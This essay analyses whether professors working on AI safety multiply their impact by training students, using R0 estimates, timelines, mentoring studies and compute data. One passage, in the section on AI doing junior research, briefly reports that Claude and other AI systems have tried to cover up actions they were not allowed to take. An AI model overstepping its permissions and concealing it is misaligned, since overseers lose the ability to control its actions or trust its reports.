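# Whether professors working on AI safety multiply their impact by training students

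## The argument that a professor's main impact comes through other people

AI safety is research meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers work at companies that build the leading AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), at universities, or at independent nonprofits. The companies and nonprofits have more money than universities and move faster. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they are doing a growing share of the work.

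Some people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI argue that a professor achieves more than a company researcher, mostly through other people rather than through the professor's own papers. A professor trains new researchers, who then do their own research and perhaps train others, and a professor's standing influences which questions the field takes seriously. Critics answer that academic careers are slow, that universities lack computing power and access to the best models, and that powerful AI may arrive before the students graduate.

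### The job and the way into it

A professor of machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, runs a research group of PhD students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD). The students and postdocs usually run the experiments. The professor helps choose the problems, meets the students regularly, edits the papers and writes the grant proposals that fund the work. The professor also lectures, marks and sits on committees. According to *Academic research*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a typical teaching load is 10 to 12 hours a week in term time. Preparation, marking and supervision probably add substantially to that.

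New professors learn much of this as they go. Raffel, in *reflecting on two years of professorship*, recalls never having written or even read a proper grant proposal before starting, and says it is not unusual for junior faculty to have never taught a class or formally mentored anyone. A student who joins a new research group may therefore be the first person the professor has supervised. Administrative work also starts immediately. Zhong (2025), a new AI professor, describes building computer-graded assignments to save hours later, and setting aside up to half an hour every Monday to log work for the year-end progress report.

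Becoming a professor takes five to nine years from the start of a PhD, assuming a single postdoc. The PhD takes four to six years, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, and many graduates then spend one to three years in a postdoc, sometimes in more than one. New professors start on the tenure track, a probationary faculty post that usually lasts five to seven years and ends in a permanent post (tenure) or dismissal. In *Season 1, Episode 1 (Scaling Down)*, Huseynov, who was starting on the tenure track in economics, expected to have roughly six years to build a record in research, teaching and funding. New professors can supervise students right away, without waiting for tenure.

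### Krueger's case for a faculty post

In *AI x-risk reduction*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2021) explained why he preferred his new tenure-track post at the University of Cambridge to a company job. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.) He conceded that companies offer more resources and fewer duties besides research. He also conceded that they are the most likely to build AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks, and that someone on the inside can influence how a company develops and releases it. He called these "good reasons, but far from definitive".

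Krueger first weighed mentoring against them. He made a quick estimate that an academic can produce about ten new researchers in five years, and someone at a company about three. Both numbers are his own guesses, not based on a count, and he didn't define "researcher". The definition matters because a professor who admits two PhD students a year has admitted ten after five years, but if each PhD takes at least four years, at most four of them have graduated. Reaching ten requires counting people still in training, including master's students or postdocs, or assuming a very large group.

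The exponential growth that Krueger also described depends on students becoming professors themselves, and few science PhDs end up in faculty posts. If everyone went on to train others at the same rate as their own trainer, a professor would account for 100 second-generation researchers after ten years and a company researcher for nine. If all ten of the professor's trainees instead joined companies and trained three people each, the second generation would number 30 against nine, the same ratio as in the first.

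Krueger also thought a professor has a better platform for advocacy, because tenure gives job security and companies tolerate little outspokenness from employees about their business. His other reasons for becoming a professor were personal: he did not much like coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone, enjoyed managing, writing and giving talks, and did not want a boss. These are good reasons for Krueger, but they don't apply to somebody who likes coding and dislikes meetings.

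Krueger thought the choice depended mainly on timelines, personal fit and the expected source of a person's impact. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most of what people do. He thought academia starts to look like a clear win if that point is five to ten years off, and he agreed with a reader that this range applied to someone starting a faculty job immediately. For someone just beginning a PhD, the range is more like 10 to 15 years. Counted from 2021, the faculty range runs from 2026 to 2031 and the PhD range from 2031 to 2036.

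Krueger's question about the source of impact was whether a person expects to matter mainly through research they conduct or lead, or through their influence on students, other researchers and decision makers. He thought influence could easily be the larger of the two for most people, and that it was for him, because all the technical research he could imagine doing seemed to have a fairly marginal effect. He made an exception for people who have a clear research agenda, can explain how it would substantially reduce the risk, and have carefully examined their belief that their own contribution would speed it up a lot. He thought they had a strong case for doing the research directly. He also agreed that someone who could join the project that goes on to build transformative AI would have more influence there than at a university, though it is hard to know in advance which project that is.

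The computer scientist David Bau (2025) makes the related claim that companies exist to provide value to customers, while academia exists to create purpose in the minds of students and in society. If so, counting the researchers a professor trains misses part of the professor's impact, because a student who would have become a researcher anyway may still leave with a different idea of what is worth researching.

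### Objections, and what Krueger did next

Readers of the 2021 post criticised the mentoring argument. One of them, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, expected good research to grow the field more than direct mentoring does, because it exposes new problems for others to work on. This critic argued that people can get mentoring from ordinary PhD programmes, and also thought that early research matters more than later research and can be done faster at a company. Of Krueger's reasons, the critic was most persuaded by the platform for advocacy, which does not depend on training anybody.

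How widely this objection applies depends on the type of research. The critic's own work aimed to clarify the concepts of the whole field. A paper of that kind can give many people its author has never met something to work on, though most technical papers don't. The critic acknowledged that the point might not apply to Krueger.

Another reader described a professor of natural language processing (the study of how computers handle text), a field where nearly all the important work comes from companies with large models. The professor's own research might matter very little, and all of the expected impact would come from graduates who take jobs at those companies. Krueger suggested partnerships with companies, a push for government money, and more faith in small test problems. Because the reader's example relies on training alone, the professor's impact depends on whether the companies would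 otherwise have found equally good people.

People other than professors also mentor researchers. In *academia and rationality pt 2*, Nottingham, a young safety researcher, remarks that people can become research mentors in AI safety at 21, whereas becoming a professor would take about six or seven more years. The friend Nottingham was talking to had research mentees while still a graduate student. A fair comparison would therefore compare professors with mentors in independent training programmes as well as with company staff, and Krueger's figures of ten and three leave those mentors out.

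One of Krueger's readers stressed how hard it is to get a tenure-track job at a top-20 university, and informally judged it harder than getting a research job at a company. Another replied that an applicant can try for the faculty job and fall back on the company, since the two paths differ by only about two years of postdoctoral work. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere in the world, and would have reconsidered academia if no university in roughly the top 100 had wanted him.

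One way around the scarcity is to consider less famous departments. A rich university with strong mathematicians may be trying to build up a weak computer science department. Its first AI safety professor would have little competition for students and would be the subject's only advocate there. But strong PhD applicants tend to go where strong faculty already are, and few candidates get several offers to choose from. If the gain comes mostly from mentoring people who already care about AI safety, the general quality of the student body matters less, because those people will seek out the professor anywhere.

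Krueger returned to the question in September 2022 with *An Update on Academia vs. Industry*, after about a year in the Cambridge job. He extended the argument about timelines, writing that it is a mistake to plan only for the timelines that look most likely. He said people should also consider in which scenarios extra effort would help and how many others are already working on each. If AI arrives very soon, there may be little anyone can do, which is a reason to give weight to slower scenarios, where a professor's students have time to contribute.

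The same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion. If the field keeps growing, a slow scenario will have far more researchers than a fast one, so an additional researcher is worth most when time is short. This objection applies fully to ordinary research but only partly to training people, because early recruits can recruit others.

Krueger's career has since moved further toward public influence. He now describes himself as an AI safety professor at the University of Montreal and Mila, a Montreal AI institute, and as chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit he founded to campaign on AI risk. Its plans included turning the US midterm elections into something like a referendum on whether the development of the most advanced AI should continue. An AI company would be very unlikely to let an employee run that campaign on the side.

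### What 80,000 Hours advises

The best-documented career advice on the subject, from 80,000 Hours, mainly distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, from contributors, who focus on carrying out the research. 80,000 Hours thinks leads probably have more impact in general. Professors are research leads, but so are the heads of teams at companies and nonprofits, so the distinction gives universities no advantage. In its review, 80,000 Hours sets professors apart by their teaching and their mentoring of graduate students, but it doesn't attribute extra impact to either. It expects personal fit to be the main determinant of how much a person achieves in any of these roles.

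For much the same reason, it advises that the decision to do a PhD should not depend much on timelines, because good fit probably matters more than the delay. PhD students also do useful research before they graduate, and they can drop out if they learn that time is short. This advice is based on the view that AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s. Someone who expects that within two or three years has less reason to follow it, at least if the PhD is mainly a route to a faculty post.

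According to the review, AI safety jobs are hard to get partly because the field is short of managers. This helps the case for training people, because where supervisors are the bottleneck, each additional one lets several others start work. This is equally true in universities and companies.

80,000 Hours' older review of academic careers in general is more positive about influence on others. It lists public outreach, advising policymakers and managing other researchers as ways for an academic to have a large effect. John Beddington, a biologist, was the UK government's chief scientific adviser from 2008 to 2013 and helped it respond to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford and recruited people who would have struggled to do the same work elsewhere. Both are among the most successful academics, so their examples give little indication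 of what an ordinary professor can expect. Neither review ranks professors above company researchers, and the older one says explicitly that academia is not always the better choice.

### Taking the claim apart

None of these writers offers a formula. The identity below is this reference's own, and its only purpose is to keep the separate claims from running together:

> total impact = own research + (students trained × difference made to each × value of their work in the time left) + influence on everyone else

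A professor's counterfactual effect on a student is the difference between what the student does and what they would have done without that professor. It is zero if the student would have done the same work anyway. The value of the students' work includes what they achieve by training others, and it shrinks if powerful AI arrives before they have had long to contribute.

The same calculation applies to a company researcher who mentors junior colleagues, so Krueger's figures can be used for the middle term, with ten students for the professor and three for the company researcher. The professor's lead would disappear if he or she made half as much difference to each student as the company mentor does, because many of the students would have gone into AI safety anyway, and if the students, who start later, did work worth 60 percent as much. Ten times 0.5 times 0.6 is three.

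## How many researchers a professor trains, and how soon

Krueger's guess of ten researchers in five years is about five times what an average computer science professor in the United States produces. A large, established research group can come close to Krueger's figure. A new professor who admits two students a year needs about nine years to reach ten graduates.

### The average professor

Researchers who study academic careers use the academic reproductive number, or R0, which is the average number of PhD graduates a faculty member produces over a career. They took the idea from epidemiology, where R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, applied this formula to yearly totals from US engineering and computer science departments:

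> R0 = (PhD graduates per year ÷ tenured and tenure-track faculty) × 20

The 20 is the average length of an academic career in years. If the number of faculty posts stays constant, each professor leaves one vacancy per career for R0 graduates, so a graduate's chance of a faculty post is about 1 in R0.

For 2018 to 2021, Roy and colleagues estimated that about 88 percent of computer science graduates would not get a tenure-track post in their field in the US. That implies that a professor trains about eight graduates over a career (an R0 of 8), or 0.4 per year. At this rate, a professor graduates two people in five years and ten in 25. The 0.4 figure is a simple ratio and fairly solid, but the job odds are rougher because they assume a constant number of posts and the data do not follow individual graduates between fields.

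A popular group can easily exceed the average, because the average includes professors who supervise nobody and departments that attract few applicants. An AI safety professor at a well-known university probably has more applicants than places, so money and the professor's time limit the group's size. Krueger had seven PhD students as an assistant professor at Cambridge, according to *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*. The average professor has about two students at a time, if each takes five years and all finish. A group that stays at seven produces seven graduates every five years, or almost nine if each PhD takes four years. Postdocs and master's students, whom R0 leaves out, could bring the total to ten.

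The number of faculty posts limits the exponential growth that Krueger described. If that number stays constant, only one of the average professor's eight graduates becomes a professor, replacing their supervisor. The number of AI safety professors can grow only if universities create posts or departments choose AI safety over another subject when they hire.

### A new research group, year by year

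Suppose a new professor admits two students every year, and each graduates after five years. The group does two student-years of research in the first year, four in the second and six in the third, or 12 in total. From the fifth year on, the group has ten students, and two graduate each year.

| Time since the professor started | PhD graduates so far | Student-years of research so far | Date, if the professor starts in 2027 | Date, if the future professor starts a PhD in 2027 |
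|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 12 | 2030 | 2036 |
| 5 years | 2 | 30 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 10 years | 12 | 80 | 2037 | 2043 |

The dates in the last column are for someone who spends five years on a PhD and one year as a postdoc, then starts a faculty post in 2033. A second postdoc would push every date back by one to three years.

The example is optimistic in assuming that every student finishes. According to *New career review on becoming an academic researcher*, an older 80,000 Hours article, only 41 percent of people who started a US PhD in computer and information science finished within ten years, one of the lowest rates of any field. At that rate, the professor in the example would have about five graduates after ten years. Completion rates are higher at prestigious universities, and a student who leaves for a safety job at a company stays in the field.

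### The odds of getting the job

The figures in the last column also apply only to someone who becomes a professor. Someone choosing a career at the start of a PhD should multiply the number of graduates by the chance of becoming one. If that chance is 1 in 8, the expected number of graduates after ten years falls from 12 to 1.5.

This is too pessimistic for a person who wants the job, because many PhD students don't. Roy and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term career in academia. They also cite a finding that about a third of postdocs in the physical sciences and engineering get a tenure-track post within five to six years of their PhD. With those odds, the expected number is four.

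A person's chance of becoming a professor depends heavily on where they study. Nearly 80 percent of the tenure-track faculty whom US universities hired between 2011 and 2020 had trained at just 20 percent of the universities. 80,000 Hours estimated from similar data that graduates of the top quarter of institutions have two to three times the average chance of getting a tenure-track post. Losing the post later is a smaller risk, at least in computer science, where a commenter in one online discussion guessed that about 80 percent of tenure-track professors at top departments get tenure.

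Someone who already has a faculty offer, as Krueger did when he wrote his post, can use the table as it stands, but a 22-year-old, who may never get one, should discount it heavily. The discount applies only to the training of students, since a PhD graduate who doesn't get a faculty job can still do safety research at a company and mentor people there.

### Whether there is enough time

Critics who expect powerful AI soon object that most of these graduates will arrive too late. Krueger's thresholds, 5 to 10 years for someone starting a faculty job and 10 to 15 for someone starting a PhD, fit the table fairly well. Counting from 2027, a new professor has trained two graduates by the fifth year and 12 by the tenth. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 sees their first two students graduate in the eleventh year.

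In May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios to Qureshi on a podcast episode about careers and AI. In the fastest, AI can outperform people at most tasks by 2029; in the slowest, progress plateaus for decades; and the third falls in between. Todd did not think everyone should bet on the fastest scenario, because a new graduate has far less influence now than a senior government official. He thought each should weigh the urgency against their career stage.

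In the fastest scenario, a professor who starts in 2027 gets about six student-years of research by 2029, all of it from people in the first two years of a PhD. Somebody who starts a PhD in 2027 has trained nobody by then. In the slowest scenario, both have decades to train people. The two differ most in the middle scenario, because the professor has time to produce graduates and the new PhD student may not. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger objection to setting out to become a professor than to staying one.

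Recent evidence makes the fast scenario harder to dismiss. Todd told Qureshi that several forecasters with good records gave a 10 percent chance that AI would begin to automate AI research during 2026, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude models made the ratings, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

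The nonprofit METR, an outside evaluator, reached a compatible conclusion in November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away.

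Extrapolations of this kind could easily be wrong in either direction. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to forecast how the automation of AI research will unfold. An extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance and equally hard to rule out. This supports one of 80,000 Hours' arguments for giving timelines little weight when deciding whether to do a PhD, which is that a delay does less expected harm when the date is very uncertain, because there is a fair chance that the delay won't matter.

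The delay is also smaller than it looks because, as 80,000 Hours points out, people spend the first couple of years of any research career learning the basics. The 12 student-years in the table come before anyone graduates, and a student who drops out after two years to join a company has still had two years of training.

These replies are good arguments for a professor who already has students, but weaker ones for planning to become a professor. A person who drops out of a PhD in 2029 because AI is advancing quickly may have made a sensible choice, but will never supervise the students who were supposed to multiply their impact.

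Some researchers at AI companies have already shortened their planning horizon. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, used to focus on a long-term programme to understand them fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's shift over the previous year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift towards directly useful problems, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

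Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present needs. Staff have to investigate misbehaviour by current models, and reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. The team also continues some basic science. Neither change amounts to a forecast that little time remains, but 18 months is less than a third of a five-year PhD, so if a student picks a thesis topic to suit a company's current priorities, those priorities will probably change before the student graduates. Shorter projects within the PhD avoid this problem. A professor could also take up the long-term questions that the companies have put aside, which is a good use of a university only if AI progress is slow.

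### When AI does the junior research

In 2021 one reader of *AI x-risk reduction* told Krueger that exponential progress would come from software that builds on early advances in AI, not from adding more people. The reader doubted that human researchers would contribute much directly. If so, training students loses much of its value before the last of them graduate.

AI has become good at several tasks that professors normally give to beginners, such as rerunning the code and data behind a published paper to confirm its results. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Many people also learn to do research by reproducing papers. 80,000 Hours recommends it to newcomers and quotes Google DeepMind's rough hiring test for research engineers,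 which was whether a candidate could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. That is harder than rerunning somebody else's code, but it is the same kind of work.

A professor who can give an experiment to an AI agent has less need for a student to run it. Students' work during the PhD is then worth less, and they get less practice at the tasks that earlier generations learned from.

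People who can direct and check the work may become more valuable for the same reason. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A well-trained researcher therefore gets more out of the same AI than a novice.

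Todd gave Qureshi the example of radiologists. AI reads medical images well, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that, and their employment has risen. Engineers who review AI-written code are also busier than before. AI safety especially needs human judges, because the models that could do the research are the kind of system whose trustworthiness is in question. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A safety team takes a considerable risk if it accepts such a system's conclusions without checking them.

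But the benefit may not last. Todd's other example was the cash machine. It halved the staff each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and the number of bank tellers rose for 20 years before online banking reduced it. Research could go through the same two phases much faster. AI is also improving at choosing a direction, the part of research still left to people. Anthropic tested Claude on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

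Automation therefore probably raises the value of people who are already trained, or will be within a few years, and lowers the expected value of those who would start training in the mid-2030s. It also changes what a professor should teach, because a student who spends the first two years learning to run experiments by hand may be practising a skill the field no longer needs. Students can be useful much earlier than the table implies if they start by directing AI agents and looking for errors in the results.

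### Faster ways to add researchers

Several routes into AI safety take months instead of years. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI has offered a six-month residency. 80,000 Hours has also seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, and by 2026 one of its advisers had written a guide to getting into the field in three months.

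Such programmes train far more people than a professor does. A mentor who takes two people in each of two three-month rounds a year has mentored 20 after five years, while the new professor in the table has two graduates. But those 20 people have done a combined five years of research under the mentor, while the professor's students have done 30 years. Many of the 20 also arrive with a degree or a PhD in progress, so part of their training comes from a university.

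The short programmes are better at preparing contributors than research leads. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit of a PhD is practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, and the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. If AI takes over carrying out projects before it takes over setting research agendas, the slower PhD training will teach the scarcer skill. People can also learn that skill without a PhD, since contributors at companies can work their way up to research lead, and at some large companies the boundary between the two roles is increasingly blurred.

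Contributors to an online forum have argued over whether universities or companies will train more alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. One described academia as the only system that will produce high-quality researchers in large numbers over the next few years, and called MATS impressive but tiny. Another disagreed and was willing to bet that companies would train many more. This side pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs and give them at least some mentoring. One person had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree and received direct guidance from a manager, but warned that the case was unusual. Another contributor doubted that the incentives inside Google and Google DeepMind suit training researchers from scratch.

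Nobody in the exchange gave a count, and the two sides partly meant different things by training a researcher. If a university teaches someone to do research during a PhD, and a company then hires them and spends a year teaching them alignment, both have trained an alignment researcher. The companies' advantage is clearest for people they hire with little research experience. Universities still do most of the early training for the rest, though the defender of academia worried that professors willing to supervise AI safety students keep leaving for company jobs.

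Persuading existing professors to take up AI safety would avoid most of the delay. *The role of academia in AI safety* describes existing faculty as in a great position to work on the subject from within a university. They have students, funding and often tenure. If a professor takes up AI safety in 2027, a third-year student who changes topic could graduate around 2030, eight years before somebody who starts a PhD in 2027 would graduate their first student. Sometimes a professor takes up the subject because a student got them interested in it.

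A professor who switches to AI safety may know little about it at first. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* counts the supply of senior researchers among academia's strengths, but a commenter replied that most people doing safety research at universities have advisers without well-developed ideas about the long-term problem. Students can get some of that knowledge elsewhere, for example from a three-month programme in the middle of a PhD. Someone who persuades a professor to switch gains much of the multiplier without having to become a professor first.

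## How much difference the professor makes to each student

Many students who join an AI safety professor's group have already decided to work on AI safety. Most people in Krueger's group at Cambridge, for example, had reportedly gone there specifically to work on it with him. A professor can train such students well, but most of them would probably have entered the field anyway.

AI safety currently has no shortage of interested people. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety research is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia "is not hurting for students". An extra professor therefore mostly gives places to students who already wanted them, and the value of each place depends on what the student would have done without it.

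### Who would have had the place otherwise

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an online post by someone who left a German PhD in AI safety, contains a good argument for universities. A student who cares about AI safety may take a PhD place from somebody who doesn't, which adds a researcher to the field. An AI safety organisation that hired the same person would otherwise have hired another safety researcher.

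This argument is strongest when the supervisor's own subject isn't AI safety. If a student didn't take a place with an AI safety professor, the professor would probably give it to another safety applicant, just as a company would. But the professor adds safety places that might not otherwise exist, because the university could have hired an expert in computer vision, whose students would have studied that instead. By contrast, if a mentor on a company's safety team had not taken the job, the company would probably have hired someone else who works on safety.

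Krueger's guesses of ten trainees and three show how large this advantage has to be. Let *a* be the share of the professor's trainees who would not have worked on AI safety otherwise, and *c* the same share for the company researcher. The professor adds more people only if

> 10*a* > 3*c*, or *a* ÷ *c* > 0.3

If half of the company researcher's trainees are additional, just over 15 percent of the professor's students need to be additional for the professor to match the company researcher. That share is low, but more realistic numbers raise it. After ten years, a new professor with 12 PhD graduates, compared with six trainees at the company, needs a share half as large as the company researcher's. After five years, with two graduates compared with three trainees, the professor's share would have to be 1.5 times as large.

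The calculation counts only trainees who would not otherwise have entered the field, but a professor can also make the others more productive. Suppose two of a professor's ten students would not otherwise have entered the field, and the professor makes the other eight a quarter more productive. The total gain equals four researchers (2 + 8 × 0.25), and half of it comes from students who would have worked on AI safety anyway.

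Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is almost certainly the *Alignment Newsletter* writer who told Krueger that good research grows the field more than mentoring does. Shah argued that people can get mentoring from ordinary PhD programmes. If so, a student without an AI safety professor would often have a competent professor in a neighbouring subject instead, and the AI safety professor deserves credit only for the difference between the two. But people still need research skills to work on the problems that new research opens up, so growing the field through research partly depends on somebody else's mentoring.

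### What a good supervisor teaches

Adam Gleave, founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks a PhD is usually the best way to become a research lead. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan explain that testing an idea can easily take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell immediately whether it is promising. Over a five-year PhD, a student who learned only from finished experiments would get results on about ten ideas, while one who brought a mentor an idea every week would get feedback on about 250, along with the mentor's reasoning.

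A mentor's opinion is weaker evidence than an experimental result, so the method works only if the mentor has good judgment. Gleave and colleagues concede that the quality of supervision varies a lot and that becoming a research lead typically takes about five years.

Gleave and colleagues write that a PhD by default trains students well to predict whether a project will work, but does little to help them judge whether the result would matter for AI safety. A supervisor who works on AI safety can teach that judgement every week, which is probably the clearest benefit to a student who would have done a PhD anyway. Gleave and colleagues also think that an engineering job at a top AI safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

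*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes PhD training much less favourably. Students work on a project for months or years before learning whether it worked, and their supervisor may meet them only once a week and may not be an expert in the topic. Companies and nonprofits usually provide more frequent check-ins and a team to learn from. Their staff also hear immediately about safety problems in new models, while academics may spend years on a problem that nobody at a company has. According to the post, PhD students also tend to be unhappy, and the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Those two careers show that a PhD isn't required, but not that most people could do as well without one.

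The two posts disagree less than it seems. Both treat the quality of the mentor as more important than almost anything else, and both value the freedom a PhD gives students to develop research taste, the ability to recognise which problems are worth pursuing. One author considers a weekly meeting to be little supervision, but it is more than Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week.

People disagree mainly over which skill matters. Gleave agrees that engineers on a good team learn to carry out experiments faster than PhD students do. But managers at companies often set the research agenda, so junior staff get little practice at choosing a direction. A professor therefore makes the most difference to students who want to become research leads, and perhaps none to someone who would make an excellent engineer.

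Research on other sciences offers some evidence that mentors pass on more than technical skills. A carefully controlled study from Northwestern University, reported in Chemistry World, found that students pick up hidden know-how from their mentors. The study left out students who never published or who quit early, so it cannot show how often mentoring fails. Famous supervisors can also choose their students, and Grove reported in *Junior researchers ‘cited more if PhD supervisor is well known’* that this may partly explain why those students are cited more. An AI safety professor with many applicants can choose too, and so should not take full credit for what the graduates achieve.

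Other people at the university also train the student. In *Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort*, support from the wider research community reduced or closed the gap for students whose own supervisors were less helpful. An AI safety professor therefore probably matters less to each student in a department with several safety researchers than in one with no others, where neglect by that professor would also do more harm.

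### The shortage of supervisors

MATS Research, which runs the three-month training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the people AI safety organisations need. Many talented juniors were applying, but there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. Because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. MATS's report summarises impressions and contains no measurements, but the shortage matches what 80,000 Hours has observed.

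However, when a senior researcher leaves a company to become a professor, the company's junior researchers lose a supervisor. The field gains if the researcher can supervise more people or teach them better at the university, or if the company can find a replacement more easily than the university could have found another AI safety professor.

The difference a professor makes also depends on what they train students to do. Most organisations still want people who can quickly run experiments within an existing agenda. But they also expect AI to take over much of that work, and most of the technical organisations expect people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. Graduates who mainly run experiments may soon be competing with many other applicants, and graduates who can lead research may be able to supervise some of them.

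A known AI safety professor can also help graduates get hired. Interviewees put little weight on ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", but a lot on assessments from safety researchers they trust. They also found that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from somebody who works well only under close supervision. A professor has had years to make that judgment. Still, if the number of jobs is fixed, a trusted reference mostly changes who gets one, so the field benefits only as far as the reference helps employers choose better people.

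### Large groups and divided attention

A professor who takes more students has less time for each. In *Safety in numbers?*, Howy Jacobs (2024) estimates from experience in the life sciences that proper supervision takes at least 10 percent of a professor's working time per student. Jacobs concludes that nobody should have more than five PhD students at once, even if postdocs help. By this standard, Krueger's group of seven at Cambridge is too large. A professor who admits two students a year and reaches ten would have no time left for teaching or grant proposals.

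The best data on group size come from Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*. They combined a crowdsourced record of who mentored whom with a database of publications, to cover 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each student, they counted how many people the same mentor had trained within five years of the student's graduation. They compared the quarter of students from the largest groups with the quarter from the smallest.

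Xing and colleagues counted a student as having "survived" in academia if he or she went on to train at least one person within 25 years. In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30 to 40 percent lower for students from large groups than for those from small ones. In physics in 1990, 61 percent of students from small groups survived, compared with 33 percent of those from large groups, according to Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave*. But the survivors from large groups trained more people and received more citations than those from small groups.

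If group size caused the whole difference, doubling a professor's group would add almost nothing to the number of supervisors in the next generation. At the 1990 physics rates, about three of five students in a small group would become supervisors (5 × 0.61 = 3.05), as would about three of ten in a large group (10 × 0.33 = 3.3). However, the supervisors from the larger group would each train more people.

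Group size probably doesn't cause all of the difference in how many students stay in academia. Xing and colleagues matched students on measures such as their early publications and their mentor's productivity, and students from big groups were still less likely to stay. The researchers think the mentor's limited attention is responsible. In big groups, the students who stayed had written more papers with the mentor than those who left. But mentors may also give more time to students who already look promising, and the researchers didn't match students on whether they wanted an academic career.

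The result also applies imperfectly to AI safety. The study counts graduates who never formally supervise a student as dropouts, even if they join an AI company's safety team, which may be one of the best outcomes for an AI safety professor. The study found a similar pattern when it defined survival by publications ten years after graduation, which would include some company researchers but not those whose work stays internal. The main analysis also covers only people who graduated by 1995, in sciences where companies were not running the field's most advanced experiments.

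A later version in *Nature Human Behaviour* used data on more than 1.5 million researchers and found the same trade-off, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025). This makes the pattern more convincing but does not solve the problem of what counts as a dropout. Competition for a supervisor's time is the part most likely to apply to AI safety, since students there need their ideas judged regularly at least as much as chemists do.

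### What students can study without a company's computers

Students can learn only from experiments they can run, and universities have little computing power for training and running AI models. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, according to Transformer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no budget to rent more online.

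Four GPUs are enough for much published research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large, general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and academics led more than three times as many papers as company researchers. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, but more strongly with total computing speed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) showed that four GPUs can retrain a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in 18 days. The original training took 64 GPUs for three days.

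Published papers leave out the experiments that nobody attempted for lack of compute. In the discussion under *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, one researcher called compute a "medium-sized deal" but recalled regularly dropping ideas because there wasn't enough of it. Academics can often demonstrate a method on a small model, but they then need someone with a larger budget to like it enough to test it at scale. However, *Resource Democratization*, an older survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found more concern about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between universities and companies.

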